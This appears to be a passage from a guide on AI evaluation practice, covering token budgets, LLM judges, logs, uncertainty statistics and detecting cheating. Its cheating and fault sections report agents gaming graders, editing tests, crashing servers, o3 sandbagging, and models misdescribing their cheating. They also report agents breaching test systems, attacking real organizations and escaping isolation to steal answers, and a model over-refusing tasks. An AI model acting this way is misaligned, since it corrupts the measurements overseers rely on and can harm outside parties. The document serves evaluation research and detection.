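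Evaluators can also use a fixed token budget for one long attempt or split it among several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts solved 61% of the questions at the full budget, compared with 42% for one long attempt. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the figures were much closer, at 65% and 63%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. A long proof or calculation may need more than a tenth of the budget.

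### How larger budgets changed cyber scores

The budget is the limit on what an agent may use in one attempt. Evaluators set it in tokens, turns (steps in which the model replies or uses a tool), hours or dollars. Until recently, the limit made little difference in cybersecurity tests because agents soon lost track of their work and gained little from extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reported that this had changed for models released from November 2025 onward.

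AISI and its study partner, Irregular, each ran some of their private cyber tasks with much larger limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Success rates rose for both older and newer models, but more for the newer ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models' ability.

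AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If the pattern continued, matching the gain from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would require another twentyfold increase, to a billion tokens. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, later used data on ten models and 71 cyber tasks. The models ranged from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Each had five attempts per task at up to 50 million tokens. The researchers compared each model's score at the full budget with its score at half the budget, and counted it as still improving if it was gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models met this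 threshold, but it is low. With 355 attempts per model, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to meet it. Still, the result shows that 50 million tokens was not a clear ceiling for any of the ten.

AISI also uses a longer test called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the test with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that with up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both models would have scored zero for full completion if the evaluation had been capped at 10 million tokens.

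A low token limit cuts off long tasks first. AISI found that the fewest tokens an agent needed to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled person. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. The limit therefore affects a popular measure called the time horizon, which in AISI's version is the length of task, in human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the estimate for the strongest models from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others because it is probably longer than any task the models attempted. When AISI described this set of tasks earlier in the year, the longest took 12 hours.

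AISI nevertheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its main record of progress in these tasks. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, but says it keeps results comparable over time. AISI also needs the limit to calculate a horizon, because the newest models succeed too often without it. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI deals with this conflict between comparability and performance optimization by publishing results at both small and large budgets.

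### Budgets outside cybersecurity, and comparing reports

Larger budgets don't help on every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five other benchmarks, starting from the budgets evaluators commonly use and then increasing them. The gains below are averages across the six models, in percentage points (or the equivalent on HealthBench's own scale).

| Benchmark | Common budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain |
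|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, each worth more than eight points. The small gains on the two programming benchmarks also need careful interpretation, because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the common range, and evaluators who work near the bottom miss much larger gains. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is the clearest case where budget hardly matters. According to AISI, this is because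 extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code, and a model giving medical advice has no such check.

The main danger in comparing two reports is mistaking a difference in token budget for a difference in ability. Suppose an older model scores 40% at 2.5 million tokens and gains 2 points with each doubling, while a newer one scores 45% and gains 6. At 50 million tokens they reach about 49% and 71%, so the gap between them grows from 5 points to 22. If one report used 50 million tokens for the older model and another used 2.5 million for the newer one, the older model would appear to be ahead. AISI found a real effect of this kind in its record of progress, where the trend in time horizons for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

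McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a curve of scores over a range of budgets and comparing generations of models at matched budgets. If the curve is still rising at the highest budget, the score is a lower bound. Few published reports allow such a check. Of 61 sources, including benchmark papers, company model reports and leaderboards, 69% gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 46% did not state how many submissions a model could make. Some of those tests may have had no limit, but a reader can't tell.

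The unit of the limit also makes scores harder to compare. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations set a maximum number of turns and TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task, so McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate the equivalent in tokens from their own runs. A time limit favors a model on fast hardware, because it can write more in the same time. A dollar limit allows more work after a price cut, so a score can improve from one year to the next without any change in the model.

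Large budgets become expensive over a full evaluation, even though a single attempt is affordable. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. To help choose a budget, Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $1 each produce one success, ten at $4 produce five, and ten at $10 produce six. The cost per success is then $10, $8 and about $17, so $4 is the most economical limit.

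The economical limit suits a buyer. If the rail agency plans to spend a few cents on each conversation, it should test at that level, because performance at $50 is irrelevant to it. The same limit could be a mistake in a risk assessment, because the model is capable of the sixth success in the example and a well-funded attacker could pay for it.

### Scoring by program or by LLM judge

When a task has a checkable result, a program is the better grader because it applies the same rule every time and costs almost nothing to rerun. An LLM judge may misread the rubric, favor long answers or grade the same answer differently when run again, so its scores need to be checked against human scores.

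Suppose the rail agency uses a judge to decide whether its assistant explained each refusal correctly, and the judge passes 70% of 1,000 answers. The agency picks 200 of the answers at random and has clerks grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The results might look like this:

| | Clerks pass | Clerks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 120 | 20 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 56 |

The judge agrees with the clerks on 176 of the 200 answers, or 88%, but most of its mistakes are passes for answers the clerks failed. It passed 140 answers in the sample and the clerks passed 124, so it overstated the pass rate by 8 points. Subtracting those 8 points from the judge's 70% gives a better estimate of 62% for all 1,000 answers. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, a technique the International Network suggests, which combines many machine scores with a smaller number of human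 ones.

The judge's rate of agreement with the clerks also needs a baseline, because a judge that passed every answer in this sample would agree with them 62% of the time. At least two clerks should grade the same answers independently, because if they often disagree, the rubric is probably too vague for any grader. The sample should include answers from every assistant in the comparison. Although a judge that scores them all 8 points too high leaves their order unchanged, one that overrates only the assistant with the longest answers can put the wrong vendor first.

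Repeated attempts magnify the effect of a judge's errors. A judge that wrongly passes 2% of bad answers has little effect when the model gets a single attempt. If the model gets ten attempts and any pass counts, ten bad answers have an 18% chance of earning credit. McFadyen and colleagues used an LLM judge for both Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where ten short attempts helped most. They therefore checked separately whether an unreliable judge had caused the gains, and found that it had not.

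### Sensitivity analysis

An evaluator can't avoid choosing settings, but can find out how much the choices matter. In a sensitivity analysis, the evaluator repeats the test with one setting changed and everything else fixed. The draft discusses such analyses under Practice 2.1. Here are invented results for two rail assistants:

| Setting changed | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 70% |
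| Passengers' requests reworded | 69% | 71% |
| Token budget doubled | 75% | 79% |
| Different LLM judge | 73% | 69% |

The choice of judge hardly matters here. A's lead disappears when passengers phrase things differently, and B is ahead if the agency can afford a larger budget. An agency that ran only the first test would have bought A with some confidence. (A real analysis would also have to allow for chance differences between runs.)

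Changing one setting at a time can miss the effects of combining them. For instance, extra attempts add little at a temperature of zero, because the answers are nearly identical, but may add a lot at a higher temperature. Testing every combination would be too expensive, so evaluators have to guess which settings are likely to interact. They can save money by using a subset of the items, or by starting with changes to the scoring, which require no new answers from the model.

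### Code, small runs and logs

For Practice 2.2, the International Network recommends numbering versions of a test as software engineers number releases. Starting from a number such as 1.0.0, the evaluator raises the first digit for a major change in design, the second for an addition or adjustment, and the third for a bug fix. Each score can then be traced to the exact test that produced it. But a small bug fix sometimes changes scores more than a redesign does. Correcting a grader that accepts empty replies, as τ-bench's did, would count as a bug fix and could remove a large part of an agent's score. Evaluators should rerun or rescore older models after any change to the grading, whatever the version number.

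The guide also recommends building the test from separate modules, so that an evaluator can replace the judge or the scaffold without changing the rest. This makes a sensitivity analysis much easier. Shared software such as Inspect, which AISI developed, provides many of these modules and reduces the risk of errors that evaluators might introduce by writing their own.

Practice 2.3 covers running the evaluation. The International Network advises starting with a few items to check that the scores are plausible and that the software is saving its logs, then moving to larger runs. If the rail agency's test sends dates in the wrong format, ten conversations will be enough to show the fault. Small runs also expose items that don't work. McFadyen and colleagues used 86 of TerminalBench's 89 tasks because the scoring software for the other three did not reliably return a result.

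A complete log contains the full transcript and the judge's record, and it should also identify the model version, the provider, the exact code and all the settings. With these, the agency can apply a corrected answer key to saved answers without paying for new conversations. If the log includes the number of tokens used before each success, one run at a large token budget also gives the score at every smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way. The method assumes that an agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which may be wrong if the scaffold displays the remaining budget to the agent.

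The International Network asks evaluators to label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. Without labels, an evaluator with twenty runs could easily publish the best one by mistake, and readers of the score could not tell.

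## Finding cheating and faults in a test run

After the run, the rail agency has a score for each assistant and a full set of logs. Under Practice 2.4, it looks for faults in the test before it trusts the scores. A score can look reasonable even when the test has serious faults, because some raise it and others lower it. The airline tasks in τ-bench have both kinds. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found that 25 of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities that could make a correct agent fail. An agent that scores 50% on this test may be much better or much worse than its score suggests, and the agency couldn't tell which from the score alone.

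The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to debug throughout the run instead of once at the end. They should read transcripts, run automated checks and compare their scores with published ones. When they find a fault, they should document it, decide whether to rerun the affected items and record what they changed.

### What CAISI found in its own transcripts

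In 2025 CAISI searched the transcripts of its past agent evaluations for cheating. Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman published the results on NIST's website that December in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and how the evaluator built the test. A solution can count as cheating even if it breaks no written rule, and whether or not the model should have known better. CAISI's *Background* to the study explains that any such unintended solution makes the measurement less valid. It also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions can score lower than one that doesn't.

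CAISI sorts its cases of cheating into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, an agent finds information during the test about the answer, which it wouldn't have in real use. This can happen even when the benchmark is too new for its answers to have been in the model's training data. In *grader gaming*, an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

The study covers three benchmarks. In Cybench, an agent solves challenges from hacking competitions by finding a secret string called a flag. In SWE-bench Verified, it fixes real bugs in open-source software. In CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, it has to exploit a specified flaw in a server.

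| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Kind | Share of attempts that passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Read a later version of the code, which contained the fix | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Disabled a check, or wrote code that worked only for the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
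| CVE-Bench, private version (15 tasks) | Crashed the server without using the specified flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These percentages are averages over all the models, and CAISI's results for individual models are less even. Five models each attempted the SWE-bench tasks once, and all five cases of grader gaming came from OpenAI's o4-mini. They raised its score by one percentage point and didn't affect the other four models' scores. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few tasks, so the tasks themselves were probably flawed. With only 15 tasks, a loophole in one can add almost seven percentage points to the score of a model that always finds it.

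CAISI published these shares instead of corrected scores. If cheated attempts count as failures, the combined pass rate falls by 4.8 percentage points on CVE-Bench and by about 0.3 on each of the other two benchmarks. If agents had passed 20% of attempts on CVE-Bench, for example, the correction would remove almost a quarter of their successes. The true corrections may be larger, because CAISI's search could have missed some cases.

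Reading a sample by hand would probably not have been enough. At a rate of 0.3%, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has a 26% chance of seeing at least one case. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it had three language models review each transcript instead. Each model received the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. It returned a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI kept the detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

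The early versions of this system were deliberately oversensitive, and some flagged every internet search. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that its staff could discard false alarms but wanted to avoid missing a whole type of behavior. When the reviewer models disagreed, the cause was often an unclear rule in the rubric, which CAISI then rewrote. Giving the reviewers the intended solution also helped a great deal, because competition organizers hide flags in many odd places and the reviewers had been labeling legitimate solutions as cheating.

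Agents tried to cheat far more often than they succeeded. All 14 models that CAISI checked for flag guessing on Cybench did it at least once, some in most of their attempts, but guessing never worked. Other agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring software restores the original tests before grading. These attempts are evidence of how the models behave, but they don't inflate the scores. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend first checking whether a suspicious behavior occurs in passed or failed attempts.

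Newer models also try to cheat. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked did so on its cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate of attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as 14.1%, which isn't comparable with CAISI's figures for successes. UK AISI also reviews transcripts by hand, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has raised its published scores.

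It's unclear whether more capable models cheat more. UK AISI found no clear trend. CAISI cites a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. But the tasks in that study were impossible to solve honestly, so the stronger models may have been better at finding the only way to pass.

Evaluators have to examine a model's actions to find cheating, because the model's own account is unreliable. When UK AISI asked models whether they had cheated, their answers did not reliably disclose what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Models also often cheated without any mention of it in their written reasoning. In some cases, the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway.

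### Correcting the score

Suppose the rail agency reviews 100 attempts and finds 50 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 20 successes by cheating. The pass rate is 70% if the cheated attempts count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 62.5% if the agency discards them. Counting them as failures assumes the assistant couldn't have solved those tasks honestly. Discarding them assumes it would have solved them at the same rate as the other 80, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks.

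METR (2026), an independent evaluator, faced this choice in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR defines at a 50% success rate instead of AISI's 80%. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheated attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were discarded, and over 270 hours when they counted as successes. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the 95% interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these three estimates a robust measurement.

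A better correction is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. Evaluators can delete leaked answers from the test environment, stop agents from editing the files that determine their score, or add tests that agents can't see. The developers of CVE-Bench closed several loopholes in a new version, which CAISI said it would adopt.

CAISI also found that its own instructions were partly to blame. Its CVE-Bench prompt did not say that an agent had to use the specified flaw. It also banned looking up more information about the flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download and study the software's source code, as a human researcher would. The revised prompt requires agents to use the specified flaw and allows them to download the source code. Clearer rules like these also reduced false alarms in the transcript review.

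Evaluators need to enforce written rules, or a model that breaks them will have an advantage over one that follows them. If violations are rare, CAISI suggests that evaluators find and discard the attempts that broke a rule afterward. If they are common, it suggests adding an LLM judge that automatically fails any such attempt.

### From reading a sample to automated scanning

The same methods can find faults other than cheating. As CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains, the center contributed what it had learned to a joint paper with the UK institute and other evaluators. In that paper, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend the following procedure:

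1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organize the logs in a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read a sample of transcripts.
4. Turn the general question into specific signals to look for.
5. Build a scanner, which is any automated method of detecting those signals, from a keyword search to a language model with a rubric.
6. Check the scanner's output against human labels.
7. Use the results, for example to rerun faulty tasks or to analyze how a behavior affects scores.

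The sample in step 3 should include both passes and failures, and some transcripts deserve closer reading. If a successful run is suspiciously short, the model may have taken a shortcut. A run that stopped near its limit, or a model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, may indicate a problem with the tools.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a model that did unexpectedly badly on Cybench. When they read some of its low-scoring transcripts, they found it had declined some steps as too dangerous and stopped halfway through other tasks. They searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that were worded differently. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. At first this second model sometimes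 started solving the hacking challenge instead of classifying the transcript, so they rewrote its prompt.

A scanner's precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall is the share of real cases it finds. To estimate recall, people have to label some of the transcripts the scanner did not flag. On 400 labeled samples, the refusal scanner scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

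This figure probably overstates the scanner's performance. A single researcher supplied the labels, and the team used errors in those samples to redefine indirect refusal, then checked the new version against the same set. (The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next.) Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on transcripts that were not used to refine the rubric.

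Their own results on τ-bench show how much harder it is to detect faulty tasks. The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks where stronger agents did relatively worse than weaker ones. Two language models then judged whether failed attempts were the agents' fault, and the researchers checked each task by hand. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks, and the researchers agreed that 23 of these were faulty. Deleting every flagged task would therefore have removed 12 sound ones. GPT-5 missed only two faulty tasks, so its recall was 92%, but its precision was 66%.

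Human labels aren't perfect either. A team at Amazon had independently checked the same tasks, and the two teams agreed on 41 of the 50. They would have agreed on half by chance, so the agreement is real, but deciding which tasks are faulty still takes a fair amount of judgment.

Transcripts can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 sound τ-bench tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the airline's policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. For a rail agency that pays refunds, that difference could matter more than the score.

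One objection is that evaluators should build better benchmarks instead. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut in a long task. Another objection is that a success should count however the agent achieved it. This is reasonable if the shortcut would also be available and acceptable in real use, but finding the answer key online won't help an agent with a new problem. The objection about cost and reliability is harder to answer, because evaluators use one fallible model to check another. Kirgis and colleagues argue that recognizing a specific behavior in a transcript is easier than completing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than extra runs. The precision figures on τ-bench suggest that this works best when models narrow the search and people make the final decision.

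### Refusals, wrong answer keys and broken tools

Unintended refusals usually count as failures, so they can badly distort a score. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a UK AISI audit of 6,390 transcripts that found a model refusing about 30% of its tasks. The model submitted its refusals through the answer tool, so each one looked like an attempt. An evaluator can reword the prompt and rerun those tasks, but the International Network knows of no robust way to prevent unintended refusals. The evaluator should report any remaining refusals with the score.

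Wrong answer keys are easier to correct, because the evaluator can fix the key and rescore the saved answers. In τ-bench, some keys required a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade, and one contained a date of birth that didn't match the database. Ambiguous instructions need new wording and a new run. If neither fix is practical, the evaluator can drop the task and report the score with and without it. Dropping the 25 faulty tasks in τ-bench roughly doubled the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts.

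Tools and scoring programs also fail. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from other evaluators. In one cybersecurity test, installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led METR to underestimate Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. An overly strict range for numerical answers had a similar effect on Opus 4.5 in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. Evaluators can correct all of these faults once they notice them.

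Evaluators are more likely to notice faults that lower a score than faults that raise it. Dubois and colleagues, for example, started looking for faults because a score was unexpectedly low. Investigating only disappointing scores biases the results upward, and a developer testing its own model has an incentive to work this way. Reviewing passes as carefully as failures would reduce this bias.

Broken tasks can also lead models to cheat. UK AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, which made it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the institute thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules. But in some runs the agent broke rules even though it had the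 instructions needed to solve the task properly.

### Degraded models

Sometimes the fault is in the copy of the model under test. A provider may change its configuration, the software that runs the model may have a bug, or an evaluator hosting the model may incorrectly set up its chat template, the format that marks where each message begins and ends. The model still produces fluent answers, but they are worse, so its lower average score looks like a lack of ability.

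The International Network suggests comparing results on a small exploratory set with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. Its example of a small set is two to five items, which is too few for this purpose. A model that should score 80% but has dropped to 60% will still get at least four of five questions right about a third of the time. A few dozen items would be a better check. A mismatch doesn't prove that the model is degraded, since the developer may have used a larger budget or a better prompt.

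If the evaluator finds the cause of a fault, the remedy is to fix it and rerun the test. If the cause is inside a commercial provider's system, the evaluator may only be able to try another provider or report the result as a measurement of that provider's service.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when something in its input suggests it is being tested. It might be more careful than usual or deliberately do badly, and either makes its score a poor guide to real use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a high score would be penalized.

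Evaluators can remove some of the cues. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Renaming a folder is easy, but other cues, such as a fictional company with only three customers, are harder to hide.

Evaluators can also search transcripts for remarks about being tested, and the International Network asks them to report any they find and discuss the possible effect. Finding none proves little, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, a safety group, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. It may have recognized fewer tests or just mentioned them less. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in the same model. Nobody can reliably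 measure recognition that a model doesn't express, so for now evaluators can only report this problem as a limit on the result.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems that evaluated them. A model with bad aims could sabotage such a system. A more ordinary concern is that LLM judges sometimes favor their own answers or those of similar models, so it helps to use reviewer models from more than one developer.

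### Does cutting off the internet solve the problem?

Blocking internet access is a common response to cheating, and it would have prevented all six cases of solution contamination that CAISI counted on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. CAISI also reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. Some of that drop may have come from losing access to legitimate material on the site.

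A block would not have stopped o4-mini from disabling checks. It also would not have stopped agents from crashing the servers in CVE-Bench, the most frequent kind of successful cheating in the study. Agents can also find answers offline. CAISI once left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could read, and they found it. Other users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that the software's stored history included later changes, so an agent could look up how someone had fixed the bug.

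Blocking internet access also reduces external validity. In CAISI's tests, agents mostly used the internet to install software packages. On cyber tasks, they also read documentation and looked up the factors of large numbers in a public database, as a human expert might. An agent without these resources may fail a task it could complete in real use, so an offline score can understate the risk from a capable attacker.

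CAISI ran its coding tests fully offline but allowed package installation and a list of approved websites in its cyber tests. This makes sense because the latest version of a package may contain the answer to a coding task. An evaluator could instead provide an archive of packages from before the bug in the task was fixed, though this takes more work. Running a sample of tasks both online and offline, and reviewing the transcripts for cheating, would give some idea of how much being offline lowers legitimate scores.

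The UK institute has tested agents with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what they could do for an attacker, which carries its own risks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, during a routine cyber test. Agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

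Isolation can also fail. OpenAI disclosed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal benchmark answers (Vaughan, 2026, *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial*). Readers of a report therefore need the network logs to confirm that an agent stayed offline, because the reported offline setting only describes what the evaluator intended.

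## How uncertain a benchmark score is

Chance affects the scores even after the rail agency has fixed the faults in its test. An assistant that scores 80% today might score 78% tomorrow on the same requests, or 75% on a different but equally fair set. Under Practice 3.1, evaluators report this uncertainty as a standard error or a confidence interval. According to Princeton University, CAISI names chance in the model's answers and the choice of test items as two sources of variation in the draft. The two add together. CAISI also warns that the analysis may not account for prompt format or conditions in the test environment, which can also shift a score.

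### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard error is the typical amount by which a score would vary if the evaluator repeated the test with new items and new answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a simple formula for a test with one trial per item and answers that are either right or wrong:

standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*),

where *s* is the score and *n* is the number of items. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 items, a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Here that is ±5.6 points, or 74.4% to 85.6%. If evaluators repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true accuracy on items of this kind. For the two vendors who advertised 93% and 91% on this benchmark, the margins are ±3.6 and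 ±4.0 points, so the scores give little reason to prefer either.

The formula fails on very small tests. If an assistant gets 20 out of 20 requests right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the agency could be certain that the assistant never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

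The formula also assumes that the items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error for one model was three times as large. The rail agency would have the same problem if 30 of its 300 test requests came from passengers on one canceled train. Miller's correction needs many groups, so it can't help with τ-bench's airline tasks, which all depend on the same policy document.

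### More trials or more items

An evaluator who can afford more model calls can repeat each item or add new ones. Let *p* be the model's probability of success on a given item. With *K* trials on each of *n* items, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

variance = (*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*.

*B* is the variance of *p* between items, which is large when some items are easy for the model and others are hard. *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how unpredictable the model's result is on a single item. Adding items reduces how much both *B* and *W* contribute to the score's uncertainty. Adding trials per item reduces only the contribution from *W*, because repeating an item averages out the random variation in the model's results on it but gives no information about items that aren't in the test.

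For a score of 80%, *B* and *W* add up to 0.16. Suppose *B* is 0.12 and *W* is 0.04. This is close to the typical split in Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, who ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On 198 items, the 95% margins in percentage points are:

| Trials per item | Margin for all items of this kind | Margin for these 198 items only |
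|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.6 | ±2.8 |
| 5 | ±5.0 | ±1.2 |
| 10 | ±4.9 | ±0.9 |
| Unlimited | ±4.8 | 0 |

The last column treats the items as fixed, so *B* drops out of the formula. Evaluators need at least two trials per item to calculate that column, because a single trial can't show how much the model's answers to the same item vary.

Running ten trials per item costs ten times as much as running one, but reduces the margin for all items of this kind only from 5.6 to 4.9 points. Doubling the number of items, with one trial each, would reduce it to 3.9. In Zhou and colleagues' data, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most, because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The sampling temperature was low, 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at a higher one. New items can also be expensive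 to write and check. Zhou and colleagues estimate that repeating items becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model answer.

A common mistake is to count repeated answers as new items. Five trials on 198 items produce 990 answers, and putting *n* = 990 into the simple formula gives a margin of ±2.5 points. This is half the correct margin for estimating performance on all items of this kind, and twice the correct margin for estimating performance on these 198 alone. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about this size in both directions on their own benchmark.

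Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove chance from the answers. Suppose a model's probability of answering true-or-false questions correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Then *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. *W* falls to zero, but *B* rises to 1/4. The total variance is unchanged, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by repeating questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the variation came from the model's answers, while at 0.2 most came from the choice of questions. The total was about the same at both temperatures.

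### Comparing two models item by item

Suppose assistant A gets 158 of 198 requests right (79.8%) and assistant B gets 148 (74.7%). Their separate intervals, 74.2% to 85.4% and 68.7% to 80.8%, overlap a good deal, so an evaluator might conclude that the test can't separate the two assistants.

The individual requests contain more information. Suppose both assistants succeed on 143 requests and fail on 35. A alone succeeds on 15, and B alone on 5. The 178 requests with the same result don't favor either assistant, however easy or hard they were. A's lead depends on the other 20, which it won by 15 to 5. To calculate the uncertainty, the evaluator gives each request a value of 1 if only A succeeded, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise, then finds the standard error of the average:

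| Method | A's lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the two scores as independent | 5.1 points | 4.2 | −3.2 to 13.3 |
| Compare request by request | 5.1 points | 2.2 | 0.7 to 9.4 |

Only the second interval excludes zero. Statisticians call this a paired comparison, and it works because the same requests tend to be hard for different assistants. If the sample contains many difficult requests, both scores fall, but the difference between them changes much less. Miller calls the gain "free" because it requires no extra model calls. It does require both models' results on each item, so buyers can't make this comparison when vendors publish only totals.

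Repeated trials are also more useful in a paired comparison. Wang analyzed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that after pairing, chance in the answers usually caused more of the remaining variation than the choice of questions. For two models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, these were the smallest differences that would count as statistically significant:

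| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one trial | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many trials | 8 points |
| Paired, one trial | 8 points |
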